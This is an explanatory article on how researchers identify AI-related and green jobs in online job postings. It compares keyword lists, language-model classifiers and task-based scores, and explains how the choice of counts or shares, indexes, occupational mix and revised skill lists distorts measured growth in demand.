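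A fixed list and a co-occurrence rule can give very different results on the same data. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study of the freelance marketplace Upwork, defined AI tasks in two ways. The first used a list of 141 task labels that the researchers selected as AI-specific. The second counted a task as AI-intensive if at least 20% of the postings that contained it were AI-related. The study then looked at every pair of tasks that appeared together in an AI-related posting. Both tasks were AI tasks in 7.2% of pairs under the list and 23.4% under the co-occurrence rule. A threshold above 20% would have narrowed the gap.

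### Classification by language models

A language model can check a whole advertisement against a definition in plain English. Chin and colleagues used a classifier built on one of OpenAI's GPT models to label postings based on their title, description, requested skills and job category. A posting counts as AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants someone to improve what an AI has produced.

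This approach can find AI jobs whose postings contain no AI keyword. Cao and colleagues give the example of a data engineer who prepares financial documents for software that runs on a large language model. Their definition includes this job even if the posting never mentions language models. The approach should also exclude the line cook, because the model can classify the AI assistant as part of the job application process.

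Cao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick out postings related to generative AI. Two people labelled 2,000 postings, of which 450 came from a hand-picked group likely to involve generative AI. The team used 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. The model classified 97.5% of the test postings correctly and had an F1 score of 87.5%.

Those two scores are enough to estimate how many mistakes the model made. If the F1 score refers to the generative-AI postings, the model correctly flagged 35 of them and made ten mistakes. If half of the mistakes were false alarms, precision and recall were both 87.5%. However, about one in ten of the test postings concerned generative AI, far more than in the labour market as a whole. If the share were 1% and the model made mistakes at the same rates, only about 39% of the postings it flagged would be correct. The previous section explains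 why precision falls when a category is rare.

*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) compared keywords with language models for finding people with machine-learning talent among LinkedIn profiles. The test had 585 profiles, of which 153 belonged to people with that talent. The figures below are calculated from its counts of right and wrong answers.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
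| Keyword filter that found the most genuine cases | 58% | 41% |
| A more selective keyword filter | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 71% |

Both language models found more of the genuine cases than any keyword filter did. But they made very different trade-offs, and from the same profiles Gemini flagged 183 people while Claude flagged 101. Settings also matter. In another run of Claude Sonnet 4, with its randomness setting at 1.0, precision was 75% and recall was 49%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test also used profiles, which differ from postings. Cao and colleagues argue that keywords work especially well on profiles, because people usually name the technologies they have used. The keyword filters' low recall in this test is evidence against that, at least for machine-learning talent.

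Language models have also done well on postings themselves, though on an easier question. Azamnouri et al. (2026), in *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, had a model decide whether machine-learning job postings asked for communication skills. Its precision was 97% and its recall was 86%, as it missed five of the 36 postings that did ask for them. The test covered only about 50 postings and left out borderline ones, because it used only those on which the human labellers had agreed.

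Running a language model on millions of advertisements is expensive. It costs less to search for keywords first and run the model only on the matches. The model can then filter out false matches, such as postings that mention welding torches or interview assistants, but this method still misses postings that contain none of the keywords, such as the one for the data engineer.

### Building AI, using it or only mentioning it

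To examine what employers mean when they mention AI, Hiring Lab analyzed several hundred thousand US postings that appeared on Indeed between July 2024 and June 2025 and contained at least one of its 591 keywords. Software extracted the words around each AI mention and grouped similar passages into 27 themes, which the researchers merged into five categories. Each posting went into the category that fit best, or into a sixth group if none clearly fit.

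| Category | Share of postings | What the employers wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI development and use | 52.1% | Building models, adding AI to products, working with AI through prompts |
| AI recruiting tools | 13.6% | AI that handles applications or texts candidates |
| Transport load matching | 1% | AI that matches lorry drivers with loads |
| Systems design, and AI-powered services and tools | About 8% together | Networks and data storage; chatbots for customers |
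| No clear theme | About 25% | General phrases such as "familiarity with AI" |

Only about half of the postings with an AI keyword therefore clearly concerned work on or with AI. If all the postings except the recruiting and load-matching ones involved such work, the share would be about 85%. The true share is probably in between, because the group without a clear theme is mixed. Some employers in it were only describing themselves, for example as an "AI-first company", while others wanted people to use AI but did not explain how.

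The mix of AI mentions varied widely between occupations. Recruiting tools accounted for 95% of AI mentions in food preparation and service, and around 70% for nurses and medical technicians. Among driving jobs with an AI mention, 47% referred to load matching. In insurance and human resources, more than 40% referred to AI-powered platforms and tools. Core development and use made up more than 60% in arts and entertainment, marketing and management, and its share was highest in technology jobs. A keyword count is therefore a fair guide to AI work among software developers but nearly useless for restaurant staff. It could show rising demand for AI in restaurants only because more chains had bought the same hiring software.

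The categories are imprecise. A hospital that wants a data scientist and also uses an AI recruiting tool can be counted in only one of them. Hiring Lab also acknowledges that some passages about patient care and healthcare innovation were placed in the recruiting category because their wording was similar. The figure for nurses and medical technicians may therefore be too high.

The largest category also combines the bank's engineer with the retailer's marketing manager. Hiring Lab expects technology jobs in this category to lean towards building AI, and marketing and management jobs towards using it, but the 52% figure does not separate the two. A researcher studying whether there are enough machine-learning engineers needs a count of builders, while a college deciding whether to teach every business student to use AI would be more interested in the users.

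The categories that Chin and colleagues used to compare Upwork jobs with ChatGPT conversations come closer to making this distinction. Training and developing models is one category, and adding an AI feature or chatbot to an application is another. Writing or images made with AI are grouped with other writing and design work. Chin and colleagues also found that the tasks in AI-related Upwork postings had become more varied. Building chatbots and machine-learning models was the largest group of tasks, but its share fell from 21.8% in 2023 to 17.8% in 2025, while tasks such as video production and running social-media campaigns gained share. Upwork covers freelance projects that people can do remotely, so the balance between building and using AI may differ in ordinary jobs.

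## Which postings count as green jobs?

AI postings usually mention a technology that distinguishes the job from others. Green postings are harder to identify because researchers disagree about what makes work green. Some count any work that protects the environment, including waste collection and water treatment. Others count only low-carbon work, which helps cut greenhouse gas emissions. Researchers also disagree about whether to judge a job by the employer's industry, the occupation, the tasks or the skills.

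Vona (2021), in *Labour Markets and the Green Transition*, explains that "green" has two meanings in this research. A job can be green because it causes little pollution, which would include most work in catering, tourism and education, or because it helps to develop, produce or maintain something that reduces environmental harm, such as a wind turbine or a recycling scheme. Studies of postings use the second meaning. Pollution data mostly cover whole industries, so they cannot be used to distinguish one job from another.

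### An accountant and a mechanic

Whether a posting counts as a green job depends on whether the definition is based on the employer's industry or the worker's tasks. An accountant at a wind farm company could count under an industry-based definition, while a mechanic who repairs electric cars at an ordinary garage could count under a task-based one.

| Basis of the definition | Accountant at a wind company | Electric-car mechanic at an ordinary garage |
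|---|---|---|
| Industry | Green | Not green |
| Occupation | Same answer as for every accountant | Same answer as for every car mechanic |
| Tasks | Not green | Green |
| Skills in the advertisement | Not green, unless it requests a skill such as knowledge of wind energy | Green, if it mentions electric vehicles |

Saussay, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging skills and wage gaps in the low-carbon transition*, point out that the US occupation code for car mechanics covers people who repair electric cars and people who repair petrol ones. The code therefore cannot be used to separate the two jobs, although skills can be if the employer lists them.

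### Green tasks as a share of all tasks

O*NET, the US occupation database, lists the specific tasks of about 900 occupations. Its Green Economy Program put the green ones into three groups:

- **New and emerging:** occupations that the green economy created, such as solar energy systems engineers and recycling coordinators.
- **Enhanced skills:** older occupations whose tasks are changing, such as roofers and construction labourers.
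- **Increased demand:** occupations that may grow as the economy becomes greener but for which O*NET lists no green tasks, such as electricians and customer service representatives.

The simplest way to use this list is to count everyone in these occupations as a green worker. That makes every customer service representative green, including those who work for oil companies. Vona and co-workers proposed a score for each occupation instead:

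greenness = number of green tasks ÷ number of all specific tasks.

For example, O*NET lists 29 tasks for supply chain managers. Nine are green, such as reviewing the carbon footprints of storage and distribution companies, so the occupation scores 9 ÷ 29, or 0.31. Sheet metal workers have six green tasks out of 24 and score 0.25. Wind energy project managers score 1 and clerks score 0. Only about 130 occupations score above zero.

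According to Vona, a score of 0.25 for sheet metal workers can mean either that the average worker spends a quarter of the working day on green tasks or that a quarter of sheet metal jobs are green. The first reading assumes that all tasks take equally long. O*NET also rates each task's importance, but Vona reports that weighting tasks by these ratings barely changes the scores.

Every posting with the same occupation code gets the same score. Specialist car technicians score between 0.3 and 0.5, whether they repair electric or diesel cars. Construction workers score the same in a region with home insulation projects as in one with shale gas drilling.

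The electrical contractor's advertisement for a "senior electrician, solar" can get either the lowest or the highest green score, depending on its occupation code. O*NET lists no green tasks for electricians, so the posting scores 0 if software codes it as an electrician's job. It scores 1 if software codes it as a solar photovoltaic installer's job. The tests of coding software showed that detailed codes are often wrong.

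### Searching for solar and wind jobs

Keywords can find green jobs inside ordinary occupations. Curtis and Marinescu (2022), in *Green Energy Jobs in the US*, searched Burning Glass postings from 2007 and from 2010 to 2019 for three words: "solar", "photovoltaic" and "wind". A posting counts as a solar or wind job if it meets any of four conditions:

1. Its title contains one of the words.
2. Burning Glass assigned it to a solar or wind occupation, such as wind turbine service technician.
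3. It lists a skill whose name contains one of the words.
4. The employer is a solar or wind firm, which means that more than 40% of its postings that year meet one of the other conditions. The threshold drops to 10% if the firm's name contains "solar", "sun", "renewable", "green" or "sol".

Even three words produced many false matches. Curtis and Marinescu removed "window", "windshield", "woodwind", the software company SolarWinds and more than 30 others.

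The fourth condition counts the accountant at the wind company. 28% of the solar postings and 14% of the wind postings count only because of their employer. But the condition covers only specialised firms. General Electric and Siemens make many products besides wind turbines, so they fall below the threshold, and an accountant in their wind businesses does not count.

The employer rule can also exaggerate changes from year to year. Suppose a wind company posts ten jobs, five of them for turbine technicians, and all ten count as wind jobs. The next year it again posts ten jobs, but only three are for technicians, and just those three count. The measured number of wind jobs falls by 70%, although technician postings fell by 40%.

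### Lists of green skills and words

Bone and colleagues counted a posting as green if it mentioned at least one skill on a list, the same method they used for AI postings. Burning Glass compiled the green list in 2019, and 259 of its skills are still in Lightcast's taxonomy. They include nuclear power and waste removal, so the list covers more than low-carbon work. As with AI, postings that mention many skills are more likely to be counted, and green postings mention about ten on average.

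Saussay and colleagues think Lightcast's list misses relevant skills. About 40% of the skills in Lightcast's database belong to no group, which makes green ones easy to overlook, and the company has not fully documented how it chose the skills on its list. The criticism comes partly from an insider, since one member of the team, O'Kane, worked at Lightcast. Lightcast has also used a different definition. Its *green and growing* describes a project with the organisation WorkingNation that combines industry, occupation, skills and keywords, and sorts green jobs into four groups.

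The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, has a much wider list. *Measuring the Greenness of Jobs in Emerging Economies* (Delaporte, Escudero and Adamczyk, 2025) describes a dictionary of 472 terms in nine domains.

| Domain | Examples of terms |
|---|---|
| Alternative energy systems | Solar panels, wind turbine, nuclear power |
| Energy efficiency and consumption | Insulation, smart grid, lean manufacturing |
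| Sustainable building and construction | Green building, low carbon cement |
| Emissions, pollution and sustainable transportation | Carbon footprint, sewage, bicycle |
| Recycling and waste management | Recycling, garbage collection, durability |
| Sustainable agriculture, forestry and food production | Organic farming, tree planting, aquaculture |
| Natural resource conservation | Biodiversity, flood control, fire protection |
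| Environmental awareness | Climate change, sustainability, environmental |
| Environmental certifications and compliance | Environmental permit, Energy Star, six sigma |

The ILO team started from a World Bank list of 308 terms, added others from international reports and asked ILO specialists to review the resulting dictionary. It then translated the dictionary into Spanish, Portuguese and Russian and applied it to postings from Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Uruguay. Software reduces each word to its basic form, so that "installing" becomes "install", and searches the postings for the terms.

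The method also measures how green a posting is by dividing the number of green tasks by the total number of skills and tasks the software finds in it. A posting with two green tasks and eight other skills scores 0.2. Postings that score zero are non-green. The rest are "darker green" if they score at least the average for all green postings and "lighter green" if they score less. Because this boundary moves with the average, no lighter green posting would become darker green if every green posting's score doubled.

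Some of the terms don't reliably identify environmental work. Six sigma is a method for reducing defects, mainly in manufacturing, and Saussay and colleagues removed it from their own results as a false match. "Fire protection" could match a posting for someone to install sprinklers in offices. The ILO team checked 20 ambiguous words in context and kept those that employers used in the green sense at least 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the matches for a word they kept could still be wrong.

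The dictionary also leaves out job quality, although the ILO itself defines a green job as a decent job that helps to preserve or restore the environment. A badly paid job sorting hazardous waste would count as green in the data. Delaporte and colleagues look at wages and working conditions only after classifying the postings.

A newer method combines a public list of skills with a language model. In *Forecasting Green Skill Demand in the Automotive Industry*, Butt, Arrazola and colleagues (2026) studied advertisements for jobs at seven carmakers in Mexico. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the skills and, for each one, searched for the five closest of the 386 green skills in ESCO, the European taxonomy. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether any of the five was a real match. The search compares meanings, so a Spanish phrase about helping with reforestation can match the English skill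 "plant trees" without translation.

Green skills made up 4.22% of all the skills the team extracted. This figure is not comparable with the share of postings that list a green skill. If every posting listed ten skills and the green ones were distributed at random, about 35% of postings would list at least one. The real share is probably lower, because green skills tend to appear together.

### How 35 keywords became 389 low-carbon skills

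Saussay and colleagues wanted a list that did not depend on researchers' own ideas of what is green. Their data were about 200 million US postings from Lightcast, dated 2010 to 2019, with more than 16,000 different skills. To decide which skills were low-carbon, they took three existing classifications as a guide:

- O*NET's green tasks;
- the international patent class for technologies that limit climate change or help people adapt to it;
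- a list of transport products, such as railway equipment, from PRODCOM, the EU's database of manufactured goods.

**Step 1: Extract keywords.** Software picks out the characteristic words and two-word phrases in each task, patent category and product description, and gives each a relevance score. For every keyword, the researchers then calculate

log(n) × average relevance,

where n is the number of green items that contain the keyword as a characteristic term. A keyword from a single item scores zero, because log(1) = 0. They make the same calculation for the non-green items and subtract the result, which lowers the score of general words such as "equipment". Each source has its own cut-off, placed where the scores drop sharply.

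This leaves 35 keywords. Many are predictable, such as "solar", "wind turbine" and "climate change", but others are less obviously green, including "van", "coach" and "indirect contribution".

**Step 2: Flag skills with three signals.** Each signal looks for a different kind of evidence that a skill is low-carbon.

The frequency signal flags a skill if the skill's name appears in a source's green texts but not in that source's non-green texts, and if it is among the top fifth by frequency. It does not use the keywords. For patents, the researchers drop the condition about non-green texts because many solar and wind patents fall outside the climate class. The signal flags 46 skills, including "Smart Grid".

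The keyword signal adds 214 skills. It must flag skills whose names contain a keyword, such as "solar" in "Solar Farm", although the paper and its appendix both describe an exact match between a keyword and a skill's name. With 35 keywords, exact matching could add at most 35 skills, and the examples, "Solar Farm" and "Wind Turbine Construction", are not on the keyword list. Anyone reproducing the list from the written rule would miss most of the 214 skills.

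The meaning signal finds skills that share no words with the keywords. A language model turns each skill and keyword into a vector and measures how close they are. The main text says that a skill's score is its average closeness to all 35 keywords, but the appendix gives a different formula:

score = average closeness × (highest closeness − average closeness).

Under this formula, a skill scores high if it is fairly close to the whole list and especially close to one keyword. For example, a skill with an average of 0.3 and a highest value of 0.8 scores 0.15. If its highest value were 0.4, it would score only 0.03. The signal flags the top 1% of skills, or about 160. Only 35 of these are new, including "Clean Energy".

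**Step 3: Add near-duplicates.** Together, the three signals flag 295 skills, including "Solar Equipment" and "Solar Panels" but not "Solar Energy Systems". To fill such gaps, software groups all the skills by meaning into 6,668 clusters. If a cluster contains a low-carbon skill, every skill in it counts as low-carbon. This adds 98 skills.

**Step 4: Remove unwanted skills.** The researchers exclude skills for environmental work that does not target the climate, such as water treatment. They also exclude fossil-fuel skills and general energy skills, including nuclear power. Finally, they manually remove false matches such as the Solaris operating system and the Greenplum database.

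The final list has 389 skills. The 295 from the signals and the 98 from clustering add up to 393, so only four seem to have been dropped in the last step. Most of the exclusions probably came earlier, since the appendix says the excluded categories were removed from the pool the algorithm chose from.

A posting is low-carbon if it names at least one of the 389 skills, unless it also qualifies as a fossil-fuel job. About 1.8 million postings meet this definition. The electric-car mechanic's posting would count because "Electric Vehicle" is on the list, but the accountant's would count only if the company asked for something like "Wind Energy Industry Knowledge".

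### How good is the low-carbon list?

The most common low-carbon skill is "Insulation", which appears in about 226,000 postings, or roughly one in eight of the total. Some of these jobs involve insulating homes, but others could involve pipes in a refinery. "Retrofitting" appears in about 109,000 postings. One sample advertisement in the appendix, for a printer technician in Denver, counts as low-carbon only because it mentions retrofitting. Its other listed skills include fault codes and Microsoft Office.

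The results by industry also suggest some false matches. Low-carbon postings make up 8.1% of advertisements from courier and messenger companies, compared with 3.8% in construction. The list includes "Fuel Efficiency" and "Efficient Transportation", which may describe ordinary delivery jobs. Low-carbon postings are rare, so even a few false matches could noticeably inflate the total.

The technical settings have only a modest effect on the estimated share of low-carbon jobs, which is 0.87% of the total under the standard settings. When the researchers raised the keyword threshold by 10%, the list lost 82 skills, including "Electric Vehicle" and most railway skills, but the share fell only to 0.77%. When they loosened the frequency signal, which added skills such as "Heating Systems" and "Water Conservation", the share rose to 1.12%. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to the overall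 size of low-carbon work, but less reliable for deciding whether a particular posting is low-carbon.

The algorithm also involves more judgement than "fully data-driven" implies, because researchers chose the three classifications, the cut-offs and the exclusions. But they published the complete list of skills, so others can see what they counted and change the list.

### From 0.9% to 20% of US employment

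The main estimates of green employment in the United States all fit one formula:

green share of employment = Σ g(k) × e(k),

where e(k) is occupation k's share of total employment and g(k) is the part of the occupation that counts as green. The estimates differ in how they choose g(k). Under the all-or-nothing rule, g(k) is 1 for every occupation on O*NET's green list. Under the task measure, it is the greenness score. Saussay and colleagues set it to the share of the occupation's postings that are low-carbon.

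For example, if sheet metal workers made up 1% of all employment, they would add 1 percentage point to the total under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.25 points under the task measure. If 4% of their postings were low-carbon, they would add 0.04 points under the posting method.

| What counts | Share of US employment | Approximate number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in an occupation on O*NET's green list | 20% | 29 million |
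| The same, without the "increased demand" group | 11% | 16 million |
| Occupations in proportion to all their green tasks | 3.2% | 4.6 million |
| Occupations in proportion to their low-carbon tasks | 1.5% | 2.2 million |
| Occupations in proportion to their low-carbon postings | 0.9% | 1.3 million |

The first two rows come from Vona, and the last three are averages for 2010 to 2019 from Saussay and colleagues. Each number of workers is that row's percentage of the same total, about 144 million.

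Most of the range comes from whether an occupation counts in full or in part, not from whether green means low-carbon. The 20% figure includes workers in the "increased demand" occupations, which have no green tasks, although researchers sometimes describe it as the share of workers in occupations with at least one green task. Without that group, the figure is 11%. Counting the remaining occupations in proportion to their green tasks lowers it to 3.2%, and leaving out tasks that do not target the climate roughly halves that.

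The 20% figure is much too high an estimate of the share of people who do green work. Vona notes that a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of businesses that produce green goods and services put the share at about 2% to 3%. The survey did not use O*NET's tasks, so it is good evidence for the task measure and against the all-or-nothing rule.

The support for 0.9% is weaker. Saussay and colleagues compared their results with the task measure across 12 broad occupational groups and found correlations of about 0.6, so the two methods agree only moderately on where the green jobs are. They also regard 1.5% as close enough to 0.9% to confirm their approach, though it is two-thirds higher. The comparison is not fully independent either, because O*NET's green tasks were one of the sources of the 35 keywords, the researchers chose the low-carbon tasks by hand, and Vona helped to develop both methods.

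The 0.9% estimate also depends on the assumption that low-carbon jobs are as common among existing workers in an occupation as among its postings. If solar installers change jobs more often than other construction workers, or if their employers are expanding faster, postings will overstate solar installers' share of employment.

### Broad or narrow?

The best argument for a broad definition is that environmental policy covers more than the climate. An engineer who keeps sewage out of a river does green work in any ordinary sense, even if emissions stay the same. A low-carbon list would leave out much of the work in conservation, forestry and waste that the ILO's dictionary is designed to find. A government that wants to know how many jobs depend on the wind industry also has good reason to count its accountants, who might lose their jobs if the industry shrank.

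A narrow definition suits questions about climate policy and training. Many of the jobs that Saussay and colleagues exclude are in labour-intensive activities such as waste and water treatment, so a broad total could rise because cities hired more refuse collectors, even if low-carbon work had not changed. A college planning courses for the energy transition needs to know how many mechanics must understand electric cars, not how many accountants work for wind companies. Narrow lists can also leave out vague words such as "sustainable", which is in the ILO's dictionary but which a bank might use when advertising for a manager who can deliver "sustainable growth".

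Some postings are hard to classify under either choice. Nuclear power stations emit very little carbon, but Saussay and colleagues, who study low-carbon work, exclude nuclear skills on the grounds that they are not specific to cutting emissions. The ILO includes them as low-carbon though not renewable, and Bone and colleagues count them as green. A posting for a nuclear engineer therefore counts as green in two of the three studies.

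Researchers can show how much it matters which skills count as green by counting postings both ways. When Saussay and colleagues added back skills in nuclear energy, wastewater and soil protection, the green share of the same postings rose from 0.87% to 1.13%, an increase of about 30%.

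## How is growth in demand calculated, and what distorts it?

The Australian job site SEEK reports monthly on the advertisements it carries. In October 2026, advertisements mentioning AI skills were up 72.6% on a year earlier, while all advertisements were down 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. AI skills appeared in 2.6% of advertisements. The 72.6% figure could be growth in the number of AI advertisements or growth in their share of all advertisements, which differ because the total fell.

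### Counts and shares

Growth in the number of AI postings and growth in their share are linked by growth in all postings:

1 + growth in count = (1 + growth in share) × (1 + growth in all postings).

If SEEK's 72.6% is growth in the number of postings, their share of all postings rose by about 84% (1.726 ÷ 0.936 − 1), from roughly 1.4% to 2.6%. If it is growth in the share, the number of postings rose by only 62%.

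SEEK describes its AI Gauge as a count of advertisements that contain at least one AI term and discusses their share of all advertisements separately, which suggests that the Gauge's growth figures refer to the count. In its March 2026 report, SEEK shows the Gauge as an index that grew by 75.1% over the year, while all advertisements fell by 2.9%. If the index tracks the count, the share rose by about 80%.

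The 84% is still approximate. SEEK's figure for all advertisements covers only those posted during the month, excludes duplicates and is smoothed. If SEEK doesn't clean and smooth the AI Gauge in the same way, dividing one by the other introduces a small error.

When total postings are rising, the number of AI or green postings grows faster than their share of the total. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, used Lightcast data to estimate that AI postings grew by nearly 29% a year over 15 years and all postings by 11%, CBS News reported. At those rates, AI postings grew about 45-fold and all postings nearly fivefold, so the AI share rose less than tenfold, or about 16% a year. US employers are unlikely to have had five times as many jobs to fill, so much of the growth in total postings probably came from more advertising online and more sites for Lightcast to scrape. The same causes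 would have inflated the count of AI postings.

A college that wants to know how many AI jobs its graduates could apply for needs the number of AI postings. The share of all postings that ask for AI skills is better for judging whether AI is becoming a more common requirement. Publishers sometimes report growth in "demand" without saying which they mean. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that US demand for AI skills rose 20% between 2023 and 2024. In the report it summarises, the US share rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, an increase of 0.4 percentage points, or about 29%. Rounding in the shares can't explain the whole difference, so the 20% probably measures something else, perhaps the number of postings.

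### Indexes and starting dates

An index expresses each value as a percentage of the value on a base date:

index = 100 × value now ÷ value on the base date.

Indeed Hiring Lab's *Global Labor Market Workforce Trends* (2026) sets each country's postings on 1 February 2020 to 100. In February 2026, the United States and Canada were close to 100 and Mexico was well above it. Each index compares a country only with its own past, so Mexico's higher figure does not necessarily mean it had more postings than the United States.

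An index can make a small category look large. In New Zealand, AI references in March 2026 were more than five times their 2019 level, but they appeared in only 2.9% of advertisements (SEEK (2026)). Readers also confuse index points with percentages. An index rise from 200 to 220 is 20 points, or 10%.

The starting date also affects the growth rate and any forecast based on it. In February 2026, SEEK reported that AI references in Australia had risen 83% since early 2024, which averages about 35% a year. A month later it reported growth of 75% in one year. These figures can both be correct if AI references barely grew in the first of the two years.

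Smoothing also makes the figures for recent months provisional. Since August 2025, SEEK's main index has used a 13-term Henderson moving average, a weighted average of seasonally adjusted figures from neighbouring months (SEEK (2025)). For a month in the middle of the series, it uses the six months before and the six months after. The latest months don't yet have six months of data after them, so their values change as new data arrive. SEEK's February 2026 report showed total job advertisements falling by 0.5% a month for three months in a row. The March report revised those monthly falls to 0.4%.

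### When the mix of jobs changes

The AI share of all postings can fall even if employers in every occupation ask for AI skills more often. This could happen if computing jobs shrank from 20% to 10% of postings in a year.

| | Computing | All other jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of postings, year 1 | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| AI postings as a share of these, year 1 | 20% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Share of postings, year 2 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
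| AI postings as a share of these, year 2 | 25% | 1.5% | 3.85% |

The total falls by a fifth because computing, where AI postings are most common, now makes up less of the market. In general,

AI share = Σ m(k) × a(k),

where m(k) is occupation k's share of all postings and a(k) is the share of its own postings that are AI postings, or its AI rate. Writing 0 for the first year and 1 for the second, the change in the AI share splits into two parts:

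- **change within occupations** = Σ m₀(k) × [a₁(k) − a₀(k)]
- **change of mix** = Σ [m₁(k) − m₀(k)] × a₁(k)

The first part holds the old mix fixed and changes only the AI rates. In the example, the total would have risen from 4.8% to 0.20 × 25% + 0.80 × 1.5% = 6.2%, a gain of 1.4 percentage points. The change in mix lowered the total by 2.35 points, so the net result was a fall of 0.95 points.

The split depends partly on which year's occupational mix the analyst holds fixed. With the second year's mix, the change within occupations adds only 0.95 points and the change in mix subtracts 1.9. Averaging the two methods gives a gain of about 1.2 points and a loss of about 2.1. In all three versions, AI spread within occupations while postings shifted toward occupations with less demand for AI, but the claim that "AI demand grew by 1.4 points after correcting for mix" is more precise than the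 method allows.

SEEK's data contain a milder version of this. In the year to February 2026, advertisements in information and communication technology fell by 13.6%, compared with 2.6% for all advertisements, so technology's share of the total shrank by about 11%. In March, 11.4% of technology advertisements mentioned AI, compared with less than 2% overall, so the shift lowered the overall AI share, but probably only slightly. If technology had made up 5% of all advertisements, for example, the loss would have been about 0.06 percentage points, which is very small for a share that grew by about 80%.

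### Holding the mix fixed

Bone and colleagues' UK data show a clear drop in the AI share in 2022, which they attribute to layoffs in the technology sector. To see how much of the drop came from the mix of occupations, Bone and colleagues recalculated the share with fixed weights:

corrected share in quarter t = Σ M(k) × a(k, t).

Here a(k, t) is the AI rate in three-digit occupation k in quarter t, and M(k) is the occupation's share of all postings from early 2018 to mid-2024. The ordinary share instead uses the occupation's share of that quarter's postings. Because M(k) is constant, the result no longer falls just because a quarter has few advertisements for programmers.

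The share of postings asking for AI skills, corrected for the mix of occupations, still fell in 2022, but less sharply. Part of the drop therefore came from a shift in postings away from technology jobs, and part came from employers asking for AI skills less often within the same occupations.

The correction has drawbacks. If an economy permanently shifts towards occupations that use AI, fixed weights remove the real growth in demand for AI skills that results. The correction can also miss changes in the mix of jobs within a three-digit occupation. If employers replaced advertisements for web designers with advertisements for machine-learning engineers under the same code, the formula would treat this as a rise within the occupation. Weights based on the whole period also change whenever researchers add new quarters, which slightly alters the corrected figures for earlier years. And because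 the weights come from the postings themselves, they don't correct for some occupations advertising online more than others, which requires official totals.

### When the list changes

Adding new terms to an AI list distorts growth if an analyst compares a year measured with the old list and a year measured with the new one. Suppose total postings stay at 100,000 and the two lists find the following numbers of AI postings:

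| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old list in both years | 2,000 | 2,400 | 20% |
| New list in both years | 2,200 | 2,900 | 32% |
| Old list, then new list | 2,000 | 2,900 | 45% |

The 45% growth figure is wrong under either definition because it includes AI work that already existed in the first year but that the old list didn't cover. An analyst who has to change lists can run both on the same year's postings and then link the two series, so that each annual growth rate comes from a single list.

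Lightcast changes the list of skills behind the AI figures in Stanford University's AI Index every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). It added 24 skills for the 2026 edition. That edition gives figures for the new agentic terms in both 2024 and 2025, so Lightcast evidently applied the new list to at least one earlier year. Growth between 2024 and 2025 within that edition should therefore not include a jump from the new terms.

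SEEK also plans to add terms to its AI Gauge as they emerge. Unless it searches old advertisements for the new terms too, some of the 72.6% growth comes from the longer list of search terms.

Even applying the same list of search terms to every year can exaggerate growth. Analysts add a term when they notice employers using it more, but have little reason to look for terms that faded years ago. The list then finds most of today's AI postings but misses some of the old ones.

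Moving skills from one group to another can also distort growth figures. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot under generative AI, while the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists them under AI agents. Comparing generative AI's 0.22% of US postings in 2024, from the first report, with its 0.41% in 2025, from the second, would therefore compare two different sets of skills. The AI agent group's 0.23% in 2025 is not all new demand, because the group includes chatbots and conversational AI, which employers were already requesting. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) nevertheless describes agentic skills as having "effectively started from scratch".

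An outdated skill list can make growth look too low. Bone and colleagues identified AI jobs with Lightcast's current list but green jobs with one from 2019. A posting that asks for a green skill employers first requested in 2022 is counted only if it also names a skill on the 2019 list. The measured growth in green jobs is therefore probably too low, and the undercount gets worse in later years.

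Between 2018 and 2023, the green share of UK postings grew by 67% and the AI share by 21%. The ages of the lists should have favoured AI, so they cannot explain why the green share grew faster, and the true gap may have been wider.

### When the supplier revises its data

A supplier can also change past figures. In January 2026, Lightcast added new national sources to its data outside the United States and published estimates of how much these sources raised the number of new postings in 20 countries. It told users that "year-over-year trend lines remain consistent with previous analyses".

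That can be checked with Lightcast's own estimates. If a revision raises the first year by r₀ and the second by r₁, then

1 + revised growth = (1 + old growth) × (1 + r₁) ÷ (1 + r₀).

The revision leaves growth unchanged only if it raises the counts for both years by the same percentage. The last column of the table shows how it would affect a country whose total postings had been flat beforehand.

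| Country | Added to 2024 | Added to 2025 | Flat total becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Poland | 5% | 6% | +1% |
| Belgium | 30% | 40% | +8% |
| Spain | 8% | 20% | +11% |
| Brazil | None listed | 30% | +30% |
| Portugal | 5% | 3% | −2% |

The Netherlands is the only one of the 20 countries with the same revision in both years. Lightcast's claim that trends are consistent is roughly true for Poland and Portugal. If the blank for 2024 means no change, the claim is wrong for Brazil, because the revisions would turn a flat market into one that grew by 30%. Lightcast may have meant only that long-run lines keep roughly the same shape, which can be true even if a single year's growth changes a lot.

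An earlier revision was even more uneven. Lightcast's *Changes to Volumes in the Global Postings within Talent Analyst* shows that it added 58% to Austria's postings for 2022 but only 28% to those for 2024. If the number of Austrian postings had been the same in both years before the revision, it would have shown a 19% fall afterwards. Singapore's figures did not change, so the revision could have made the two countries' growth rates either more comparable or less.

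Shares are safer than counts, but only if the added postings contain AI jobs in the same proportion as the old ones. Suppose AI jobs made up 2% of Belgian postings in both years and the added postings contained none. Because the additions raised the total by 30% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, the share would drop to 1.54% (2 ÷ 1.3) in 2024 and 1.43% (2 ÷ 1.4) in 2025, so a stable share would appear to be falling. Lightcast reported after the earlier revision that the rankings of occupations and skills stayed the same or similar. That is reassuring for common categories but weak evidence about one that makes up 2% of postings.

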